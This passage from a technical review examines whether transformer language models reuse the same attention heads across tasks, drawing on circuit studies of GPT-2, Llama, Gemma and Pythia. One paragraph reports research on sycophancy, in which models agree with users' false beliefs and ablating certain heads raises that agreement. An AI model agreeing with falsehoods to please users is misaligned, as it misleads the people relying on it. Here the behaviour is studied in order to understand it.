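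This is strong evidence of two separable mechanisms, but it comes from tiny models and artificial data. The evidence for pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks and altered versions that applied an unnatural change to the input or the answer. As examples accumulated, the hidden states for familiar tasks moved toward the correct task vector, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was the exception. This result alone proves little, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yan and colleagues make the same point about their small models and ran extra controls there, but they describe the evidence from pretrained models as observational. *Localizing Task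 Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between recognizing a task and learning one, and analyzes attention heads to locate each.

If the distinction holds up in large models, "recruit" means something different in each of the two modes. In retrieval, the prompt brings a stored task into use, though usually gradually. When Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct statements by one of three personas, the weight on the right persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. An ambiguous prompt can leave weight on several tasks, which fits the competing signals in Yang and colleagues' product prompts.

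When a model learns a task from its prompt, the prompt supplies the rule, and the network extracts it from the examples with a general procedure. The same units would then matter for every invented task. A search for the circuit of an unfamiliar cipher might find a small, faithful set of heads, but that would not show that the model contains a subnetwork for that cipher.

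## Attention heads that several tasks use

Different tasks could share a general procedure for inferring rules from examples. They could also use the same attention heads for narrower steps, such as detecting that a word has appeared before or copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

The most detailed test of this idea is an early one on a small model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each.

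### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a version of activation patching that separates a head's direct effect from its effect through later heads. A change in the head's output reaches only one chosen target, such as the logits or a particular later head, while the other heads keep their original outputs. They worked backward, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads with the largest effect on those heads, and so on. They patched only attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute.

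The first task was indirect object identification (IOI). Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out a circuit for it in the smaller GPT-2 Small in 2022, and GPT-2 Medium turned out to have much the same one. It completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that "John" occurs twice. (An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.)
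2. Inhibition heads write a signal about the repeated name into the residual stream at the last position.
3. Mover heads at the last position copy whichever name they attend to. The inhibition signal alters their queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".

Another head, number 1 in layer 19, does the opposite of a mover head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. This negative mover head had the largest effect of any head in the circuit. GPT-2 Medium scored the right name above the wrong one in all the test sentences.

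The circuit for the second task, Colored Objects, starts and ends with the same kinds of heads as the first, although the tasks look unrelated. The prompt gives one solved example, then describes three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Duplicate-token and induction heads first link "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the description. At the end of the circuit, mover heads attend to the three colour words and copy one.

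In the middle step, Colored Objects uses three content-gatherer heads instead of the inhibition heads used in IOI. These heads attend from the last position to the question and bring over the name of the object, so the mover heads receive a signal about which word to look for rather than which to avoid. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what picking one of the three colours at random would give. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

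### An overlap of 78%

The two circuits share 25 heads. Four heads appear only in the IOI circuit (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head), and three appear only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). The Jaccard index is therefore 25/32, or 78%, and the shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads and have a Jaccard index of about 4%. The search covered only heads, so MLP blocks that every task needs can't have raised the overlap.

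The 78% overlap depends on a cutoff. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search, the smallest threshold that included the known parts of both circuits. They say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so 78% is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. Each circuit also comes from one style of prompt, and the heads in an IOI circuit can vary with the wording.

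The two tasks share these heads, but the prompt changes how much each head matters. Head 14 in layer 15 is the most important mover head for Colored Objects, where it accounts for 28% of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, while head 5 in layer 18 matters much more for IOI.

### Repairing one circuit with the other

GPT-2 Medium always answers the Colored Objects question with one of the three colours on the table, but it picks the right one only about half the time. Merullo and colleagues traced many of the errors to the inhibition heads, which are active in this task but attend to all three colours and to the answer from the solved example, so they suppress the right colour along with the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs with those from a different prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

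If the inhibition heads do the same job here as in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should let the rest of the circuit work properly. To test this, Merullo and colleagues made each of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head split its attention at the last position equally between the two wrong colours, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

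The higher accuracy is not very surprising on its own, because the researchers had supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mostly through other heads. The IOI account predicts that the mover heads should now attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues made these comparisons only on the 496 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the changes don't simply reflect the switch from wrong answers to right ones.

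The repair experiment is stronger evidence than the overlap. The 78% figure would be the same if the 25 heads did one job in IOI and another in Colored Objects. The repair experiment tests how two groups of heads interact, and the interaction researchers had found in sentences about names correctly predicted the result on questions about colours. At least for this pair of tasks, the result favours shared parts with fixed functions.

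But the repair shows only what the inhibition heads can do when an experimenter sets their attention. A normal Colored Objects prompt evidently does not make them do it. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

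### Less similar tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues also compared tasks with less in common. In the greater-than task, a sentence gives the first year of a war as 1732 and breaks off after the "17" of its last year, so any number from 33 to 99 is a sensible continuation. The circuit for this task has 18 components, of which only 3 are also in the IOI circuit and 4 in the Colored Objects circuit. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits, is about 0.07 for IOI and 0.10 for Colored Objects.

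The low overlap comes largely from the MLP blocks, which make up half of the greater-than circuit and do most of the numerical comparison. Four of the circuit's nine attention heads also belong to the Colored Objects circuit. Three of those are induction heads, which match repeated patterns in many kinds of text, and the fourth is a mover head.

Naming a capital city shows an intermediate amount of overlap with other tasks. In "The capital of France is", early MLP blocks build up information about France at that word's position, and seven attention heads then carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Four of the seven are mover heads that IOI and Colored Objects also use, but they make up only 4 of the 16 components when the MLP blocks are counted. The tasks share the copying step but differ in how the model works out what to copy.

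The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also act as mover heads in Colored Objects, and one acts as a negative mover head, though other heads have larger direct effects in that task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can rely on different heads for the same function. This comparison was preliminary and covered only the last step of each circuit.

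Newer work finds extensive sharing of attention heads in models far larger than GPT-2 XL, at least for closely related tasks. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied how models respond when a user states a false belief and how they judge whether an isolated statement is true. For each head, Pandey measured how much the output changes when the user's belief is false rather than correct, and when the statement is false rather than true, using different facts for the two tasks. Pandey then selected the top √N of the model's N heads for each task. Two random sets of that size would share about one head.

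Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. In Llama 3.1 70B, they shared 57 of 72. The overlap depends on the content of the tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed at 13 of 15 heads when Pandey replaced the second task with another that involved judging correctness, but fell to 5 of 15 when the replacement did not. Tasks about sentiment or topic still shared four to seven times as many heads with the first task as expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. Tasks with no obvious connection can therefore overlap moderately. This is expected given Li and Subramani's finding that three heads belong to all of their task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. One of these heads attends mainly to the start-of-text token.

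In Pandey's causal tests, Gemma 2 2B needed the shared heads to resist a user's false beliefs but not to judge isolated statements, although the heads respond to falsehood in both tasks. Zeroing them raised the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Path patching 275 connections in the circuit had very similar effects in both tasks (a correlation of 0.993), so the heads can influence the judgement of isolated statements even though the model can manage without them. In the 70-billion-parameter models, removing the shared heads was no longer a reliable test of their role, even in resisting the user, probably because other heads can take over.

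### Numbers, number words and months

Continuing "1 2 3", "one two three" and "January February March" requires the same abstract step on different words. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) searched for the circuit behind each of these tasks in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. The prompts put the sequences in ordinary sentences, such as a list of people born in February, March and April, followed by a person whose birth month the model has to supply. The corrupted prompts replaced the ordered months or numbers with random ones.

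The search started from the whole model and removed one component at a time, leaving it out only if the score stayed above 80% of its original value. The table lists the four heads that appear in all three circuits and how much the score fell when each was removed from the circuit.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
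| Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

These losses would probably be smaller in the full model, where components outside the circuit could compensate.

Lan and colleagues also studied what the heads do. On a prompt with the months in order and the numerals scrambled, the head in layer 4 linked the months to one another but not the numerals, so it appears to detect items in sequence. The head in layer 7 passes this information to the last position. The head in layer 9 attends to the most recent item and promotes its successor. The MLP block in that layer seems to contribute more than the head, since the right answer usually did not become the top prediction until after that block, and removing it lowered the score by over 90% in every task. Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama 2 7B. One of them, in layer 20, promotes the next item,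 and removing it from the circuit lowered the score by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

Lan and colleagues removed the heads in each of Llama 2 7B's sequence circuits and tested the model on arithmetic problems it had previously solved. It failed 98% to 100% of two-digit additions and 92% to 96% of two-digit subtractions. When they removed random heads instead, it failed 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. This fits the idea that arithmetic and sequence continuation use the same heads, but a comparison with random heads can't establish it. Removing heads that the model needs for nearly every task would do the same damage, and each circuit has between 80 and 100 components, enough to include several such heads. The roles of individual heads are better evidence of sharing, because Lan and colleagues observed them separately from the damage.

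### Joining two circuits to do a third task

If models build tasks out of reusable parts, combining the circuits for two tasks might produce a third ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in *Circuit Compositions* on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters from scratch on these operations alone. For each operation, they learned a mask over individual numbers in the outputs of the model's attention and feed-forward layers, a finer unit than a head. The masked model had to reproduce the full model's predictions while keeping as few of these numbers as possible.

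Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, which all reorder the symbols, overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. The largest circuit kept 39% of the units, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24, so the typical overlap is weak evidence of sharing between the larger circuits.

Scoring a circuit on its whole output can also overestimate sharing. When each circuit was tested on the other operations, the copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model's predictions on the swapping task. On just the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers, it scored 0.01. The overall score was higher because most symbols stay in place in a swap, so a circuit that only copies gets them right anyway.

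Often one circuit can perform another's task but not the reverse. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its ends can both copy a string, but the copying circuit can't repeat or swap. The copying circuit is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others, as one would expect if the more complex operations included a copying step.

Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could perform the "echo" operation, which writes a string and then its last symbol again, but the joined circuit got 78% of the answers right. Joining the swapping and reversing circuits gave 33% on shifting. However, joined circuits often did worse on operations that one of the circuits could already perform. The reversing circuit alone reversed strings correctly 96% of the time,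 but adding the swapping circuit cut this to 45%.

The 78% result doesn't show that the joined circuit runs one operation after the other. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added units may push the model's activations toward those of a task the full model can already do. The full model had learned "echo" in training, so combining the circuits may have restored an ability that each had partly lost. It is also unclear whether a model trained on a few symbol operations divides its work the same way as one trained on ordinary text.

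### The same grammar in different languages

A model might also use different units for the same task depending on the language of the prompt. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. Spanish changes the verb for each person ("hablo", "hablas", "habla"), Swedish uses a single form in the present tense, and English marks only the third person singular ("speaks").

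Each prompt contains a verb and a pronoun, and the model has to produce the verb form that matches the pronoun. Gidi and colleagues patched one head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far this restored the preference for the first pronoun's verb form. For each language, this gave a map of every head's importance. They then correlated the maps of pairs of languages within the same model.

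Among languages whose verb endings change, the average correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 across changes of person and number. This test doesn't work for languages without such changes, because their two verb forms are identical. For comparisons with them, Gidi and colleagues used the logit of the correct form alone. On this measure too, two conjugating languages resembled each other much more than a conjugating language resembled a non-conjugating one.

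The English results best separate language from task. In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the verb needed its third-person "-s" than when it did not. The language is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the sentence requires. The heads seem to follow the grammatical operation more closely than the language.

A head that matters in two languages might still do different things in them, so Gidi and colleagues also compared what the shared heads attend to. The similarity across languages was about 0.93, but this isn't decisive because the comparison sorts attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else). In conjugating languages, the top heads put 69% of their attention on "everything else", so heads could attend to quite different words and still look alike. Even the average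 attention profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating languages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. These heads do attend more to the pronoun in conjugating languages (29% against 18%), which makes sense for a head that helps choose the verb ending.

Two further results suggest that the sharing arises in pretraining. In BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers released intermediate versions, the similarity between languages tended to rise during training. Across five pairs of models, instruction tuning didn't shift this similarity in a consistent direction. All of these findings concern attention heads on prompts that resemble a grammar exercise, so they don't cover MLP blocks or agreement in ordinary sentences.

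### A common core for copying from context

A search for the heads behind a task can make shared heads look task-specific, as a disagreement over heads that copy misleading words shows. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found 36 heads responsible for it in prompts about countries and capitals, and setting those heads' outputs to zero greatly reduced the effect with little harm to other abilities. When they searched on other relations, they found different sets of heads with some overlap, and argued that the heads were largely specific to each relation.

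Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revisited this with 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B, from countries and capitals to objects and their colours. They learned a mask that picks the heads whose removal best restores the right answer, and kept the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. They ran the search on each relation alone, on families of related relations and on all 19 mixed together. Their measure of success starts from the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the misleading word:

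recovery = (margin after removing the heads − margin before) / (margin lost to the misleading sentence).

If the misleading sentence cuts the margin from 5 to 1, and removing a set of heads brings it back to 4, the recovery is 3/4, or 0.75. Values above 1 mean that the margin ends up higher than it was without the misleading sentence. The main results are averages over the relations:

| Heads removed (80 in each case) | Recovery |
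|---|---|
| Found on all relations mixed together | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation alone | 1.40 |
| Found on the tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| From the family search, excluding the mixed set | 0.96 |
| Heads that the single-relation searches rarely picked | 0.08 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |

A set of heads found on one relation also worked on others. Recovery averaged 0.96 when the two relations came from the same family and 0.84 when they came from different families, such as a capital city and a type of animal. Heads specific to one relation would have had little effect on the others.

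Zheng and Shi also report that the 80 heads from the mixed search had an average of 33 heads in common with each single-relation set, where chance predicts about 6. Of those 80 heads, 75 turned up in at least one of the 19 single-relation searches, but this is weaker evidence, because about 63 would turn up by chance if each search picked 80 of the 1,024 heads at random. They found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

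The misleading word also influences the model through heads outside the common core. With all 80 heads of the mixed set excluded, the next 80 from the family search had a recovery of 0.96. Zeroing heads may also exaggerate their effect. When Zheng and Shi instead gave the mixed set's heads the outputs they have without the misleading sentence, recovery was 0.60.

The single-relation searches also seem to have picked up heads that help complete facts. Zheng and Shi tested the model on ordinary fact completion with no misleading sentence and counted how often the right answer was among its top three predictions. This happened 82.9% of the time with the intact model, 84.1% with the mixed set removed, and 72.3% with the set found on countries and capitals removed. A search on one relation can't distinguish heads that copy the misleading word from heads that help complete that kind of fact, because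 removing either can change the margin. Mixing the relations favours heads that do the same thing in all of them.

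## How a shared head's role changes with the task

Finding the same head in two circuits doesn't show what it does in each. Yang and colleagues found that one head's output in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name a manufacturer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head shows that it matters but not which function it serves, and that one head can serve several functions depending on context.

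Different heads can also do the same job, which an overlap count would miss. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that lists the contents of seven boxes, adds an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asks what is in Box 1. The model has to name both the object originally in the box and the one added. The researchers traced a circuit for each of the two objects in CodeLlama 13B and divided each circuit into four groups of heads.

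The two circuits shared the most heads in the late group, which raises the score of the right object, and very few in the early group, which links objects to boxes. Tang and colleagues then patched the heads from one circuit into the other, one group at a time, and checked whether the right objects were still among the model's top predictions. The early group was the most interchangeable, so two nearly separate sets of heads seem to do the same job. The two circuits also pass positional information through the same directions in the residual stream.

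### Influence and importance

Mohapatra and Bassett's graph prompts, described at the start, come closer to isolating a change of role. The three facts stay the same, while the instruction asks about either the two-step path from A to C ("compose path") or the direct arrow ("read direct edge"). In each of five models, they picked three attention heads at increasing depths, here called H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They chose heads that distinguished true answers from false ones and that lowered the right answer's score when disrupted together.

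Their first measure, influence, is the response at a later site to a small push at an earlier one. Each site has a task direction, the direction in which its activation differs between the two instructions, and one unit is one standard deviation along it. They pushed a head's output two units forward in one run and two units back in another, and let the rest of the network respond:

influence of i on j = (position of j after the forward push − position of j after the backward push) / 4.

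In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1 had a small influence on H3 under both instructions, 0.0107 under "compose path" and 0.0238 under "read direct edge". The full four-unit push therefore moved H3 by about 0.04 and 0.10 standard deviations, respectively.

The other measure, importance, is how much the answer margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) falls when a site's activation is replaced by its average. If the margin falls from 9 to 1, the importance is 8.

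The four sites give six influence values, one for each earlier-later pair, and four importance values. Mohapatra and Bassett treated each list as a vector and measured the angle between its directions under the two instructions. If two influences are 3 and 1 under one instruction and 1 and 3 under the other, the angle is 53 degrees. If both simply double, it is zero. They made this comparison in four of the models, first with all four sites and then with the heads alone:

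| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.17° | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.98° | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.22° | 13.48° | 4.89° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.83° | 8.50° | 12.65° |

With all the sites included, influence rotated more than importance in every model, though the difference was less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B. But the residual site skews this comparison. Replacing it does far more damage than replacing any one head, and it alone accounts for 97.8% to 99.95% of the squared length of the importance vector, so that vector can hardly rotate. In Gemma, the damage from replacing the residual site fell from 8.04 logits under "compose path" to 3.31 under "read direct edge", yet the importance vector turned by only 4.15 degrees.

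When the residual site was excluded, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. There is therefore little support for the claim that influence changes more than importance among the heads themselves. The angle also does not measure changes in size. In Gemma, for example, H2's influence on H3 grew when the instruction changed, although the angle for the three heads was less than half a degree.

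Another weakness of the comparison is that it uses only the four graphs for which the two instructions call for opposite answers. In three of them the direct arrow is present and the path is incomplete, so the right answer is usually "no" under "compose path" and "yes" under "read direct edge". Some of the difference between the tasks could therefore come from the different answers. Mohapatra and Bassett removed one answer-related direction from each task direction to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that other information about the answer may remain. They also don't report an angle for two wordings of the same instruction, which would show how much the profile changes when the task stays the same.

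### Switching the task without changing the instruction

A model that answers both questions correctly must use the facts differently under each instruction, so some internal difference is inevitable. A more informative experiment is to change the task from inside the network. To do this, Mohapatra and Bassett used two simpler instructions, one that asks whether the arrow in Fact 1 is present and one that asks the same about Fact 2.

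They recorded the residual stream just before layer 12, from the part of the instruction that names the fact to the end of the prompt, and averaged the difference between the two instructions. In these reference prompts, Facts 1 and 2 were either both present or both absent. The right answer was therefore the same under either instruction, so the difference mainly reflects the task. They then added this difference to new prompts that asked about Fact 1, without changing the text. They also ran the reverse edit.

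The edit switched the task every time. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B each gave the other instruction's answer on all 512 prompts where the two instructions' answers differed. Both models kept the correct answer on all 512 prompts where the answers agreed. Random edits of the same size didn't change any of the 1,024 answers.

The same heads also began to respond to a different fact. Mohapatra and Bassett measured this by running pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one arrow was present and taking the squared distance between a head's two outputs. In Gemma, H3's response to Fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.14 after the edit, while its response to Fact 2 rose from 0.21 to 16.7. Fact 2's share of H3's total response rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen, and its share of H2's rose by 79 and 69. The heads' influence on later sites also moved closer to the pattern on ordinary prompts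 about the other fact, with the squared distance from that pattern falling by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

Nearly all late heads made the same switch. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a head has moved completely to the other fact, the median head in the last third or so of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. This suggests that some earlier component may fetch the requested fact and write it into the stream at the last position, so that every later head reading from there responds to whichever fact arrived. Such a head could do the same job under both instructions, for example turning "the requested fact is true" into the right answer letter.

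The mover heads in the IOI circuit work in much the same way, since they copy whichever name they attend to. The role of such a head changes with every prompt if we define it by the words or facts that affect the head, but it may not change if we define it by the operation the head performs. The task edit therefore doesn't rule out shared parts with fixed functions, even though the same head responds to different facts.

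The selected heads also had little effect on the switched answer. Mohapatra and Bassett left the edit in place and restored H2 and H3 to their unedited outputs, one at a time. Each restoration moved the answer back by 0.2 to 0.7 logits, after correcting for random changes, whereas the edit had moved it by 18 logits in Gemma and 48 in Qwen. H2 and H3 clearly respond to the change of task, but neither accounts for more than about 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

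### Predicting one head from another

Even if a head performs the same operation in both tasks, later parts of the network might use its output differently. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this by trying to predict how H3's output would change when H2's did. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two directions related to the facts and recorded the resulting changes, a and b, in the outputs of H2 and H3. Each push gives a matrix b·aᵀ/‖a‖², and the average of the two matrices is the response map. Multiplying the map by any new change in H2's output gives a predicted change in H3's output.

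The experiment uses two maps from changes in H2 to changes in H3, one built with the task edit and one without it. Suppose that, in a single dimension, H3 changes by 0.3 for each unit of change in H2 without the edit and by 0.1 with it. For a two-unit change in H2 without the edit, the matching map predicts a change of 0.6 in H3, while the average of the two maps predicts 0.4. If the relation between the heads didn't depend on the task, the two maps would be the same and averaging them wouldn't change the prediction.

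For the test, they replaced H2's output with its output from a run in which one fact was different, and compared the predicted change in H3 with the real one. The table gives the mean squared errors:

| Prediction for H3 | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map from the matching condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

The matching map's error was 53.6% lower than the averaged map's in Gemma and 5.0% lower in Qwen. Compared with predicting no change at all (the first row), the matching map eliminates 82% of the error in Gemma, so it captures most of the relation between the two heads. In Qwen it eliminates only 19%, and the averaged map already eliminates 15%. Neither map describes Qwen's heads well, perhaps because two pushes sample too little of what H2 can output, or because H3's response isn't linear. The link between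 the heads depends convincingly on the task in Gemma, but only slightly in Qwen.

The maps also come from the same prompt they are tested on. A map measured on one graph might fail on another, and Mohapatra and Bassett list this as a question for future work.

In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked them whether two arrows were both present. When the second arrow is absent, the answer is "no" whether or not the first is present. They added the same vector, representing the appearance of the first arrow, to H2's output with the second arrow either present or absent. H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the first arrow could affect the answer. After they corrected for random changes, the effect in Gemma held for only one of the two arrows they tested. The instruction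 stayed the same throughout, so the result concerns context in general more than the task, but it shows that the same change to one head's output can have different effects later in the network.

All these results come from true-or-false questions about three arrows, where it is obvious which facts matter. The influence and prediction results cover only three heads in each model, out of 672 in Gemma 2 9B and 1,600 in Qwen3 14B, and those heads were chosen for their part in answering this kind of question. An influence value also includes every route through the components between two heads, so a change in the value may come from one of those components rather than from a direct link.

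### Heads that help one task and hinder another

A head's effect on the right answer can even change sign. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied this in three small Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gives four pairs of digits labeled A or B, and the model has to label a fifth pair. In one example, 3 and 5 get an A, as do 4 and 5, while 1 and 2 get a B, as do 2 and 3, because the hidden rule gives an A to sums above 7. Some prompts used rules like this one, based on size or equality, and others used rules about whether the sum is divisible by a certain number.

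Wang looked for heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then patched each head's direct path to the output to see whether it pushed toward the right label (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Across the six combinations of model and rule type, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted more than once.

Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations, and removing the writers lowered it in all six. The gains were less consistent when Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages, ranging from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The unmodified models scored only 55% to 61% on the task, where guessing would get about half right, so these heads may play a different part in a model that has mastered it.

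In the smallest model, on the rules about size, removing the writers changed the log-probability margin for the right label by −0.25, and removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so ablating the whole group would make it seem that none of these heads matters. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect creates a related problem, because the lists of "important" heads for two tasks can contain mostly opposite kinds. The top 20 heads for each model included 64% of the cancellers and 4% of the writers on the rules about size, but 8% of the cancellers and 59% of the writers on the rules about divisibility.

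In the smallest model, head 4 in layer 11 is the strongest canceller by direct contribution. It opposes the right label on both kinds of rule but supports the right answer on antonyms, where removing it lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.069. Removing it has almost no effect on country-capital prompts. Removing a group of six cancellers from the size rules, including this head, lowers the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56 but raises the logit of the correct capital.

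The antonym results are harder to interpret than the rule results. Wang compared the right label with the wrong one on the rule tasks, but measured only the right answer's logit on the word tasks. That logit could fall because the head had been raising the scores of many words at once. Wang notes that both the task and the measure change between the rule and word tasks. The single-head effect is also small, though its confidence interval excludes zero. Wang's selection method differs from the standard recipe for function-vector heads, so it isn't known how many of the usual 20 are cancellers.

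A head's contribution can change sign between tasks even when the head performs the same operation. For example, GPT-2 Medium's negative mover head always suppresses the word it attends to, which helps only when that word is wrong. Wang's source analysis suggests that the cancellers' effects also depend on what they read. When Wang kept the strongest canceller's attention strengths fixed but shuffled the content at the positions it read from, between 52% and 83% of its negative contribution disappeared. A different task puts different content at those positions, so the head's effect can change with the task.

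### The comparison with brain networks

Mohapatra and Bassett took their hypothesis from neuroscience, where researchers have found that the same brain regions take part in many tasks while the relationships between them change. Researchers usually measure these relationships by functional connectivity, which Cole, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* as the linear association between two regions' activity over time.

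Cole and colleagues scanned people performing 64 tasks built from 12 rules. One task was to press the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for two words. They estimated the connectivity between 264 brain regions during each task and calculated how much each connection varied across tasks. The connections of the fronto-parietal network, which is active in many demanding tasks, varied more than those of any other network (a score of 0.40, against a whole-brain average of 0.36). The researchers could also identify which task a person was doing from the pattern of this network's connections.

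The analogy fits the general idea that a fixed set of parts can do different tasks by interacting differently, but the two fields measure interaction in different ways. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* distinguishes functional connectivity, a statistical dependence, from effective connectivity, the influence that one neural system exerts on another. Two regions can be correlated only because a third drives both. The influence that Mohapatra and Bassett measure is closer to effective connectivity, since they intervene on one head and watch another, which most of the brain studies they cite could not do.

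*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that more closely matches functional connectivity, grouping a language model's neurons by whether they become active together. Masking one group of 37 neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic only from 86.1% to 85.4%. Neurons can evidently be active together during a task without the task depending much on them.

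The changes in the brain are also fairly modest. In *Reconfigurable task-dependent functional coupling modes cluster around a core functional architecture*, Krienen, Yeo and Buckner (2014) compared 14 tasks and found that the connectivity patterns of any two correlated at between 0.69 and 0.82. Gratton and colleagues (2018) scanned nine people many times and found that the networks depended much more on features common to everyone and stable differences between individuals than on the task. The brain evidence supports a stable arrangement that each task adjusts, and gives no reason to expect every prompt to remake a head's role.

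Brain regions are also coarse units. Each of the 264 regions contains millions of neurons, so two tasks could use different neurons in the same region and still appear to share it. The same can happen with an MLP block.

Cole and colleagues found that connectivity patterns were consistent between practised and new tasks, which suggests that the brain reuses the pattern for a familiar rule when the rule appears in a new combination. Researchers have yet to run the equivalent test in language models, which would measure a response map between two heads under one instruction and use it to predict the heads' behaviour under another instruction that shares a step with the first.

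## Why circuits overlap at the level of heads and layers but not neurons

Two tasks can use the same MLP block while relying on different neurons inside it. To find out how much this matters, Li and Subramani searched the same models for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then for circuits made of single MLP neurons. The two searches led to nearly opposite conclusions about whether circuits are specific to their tasks.

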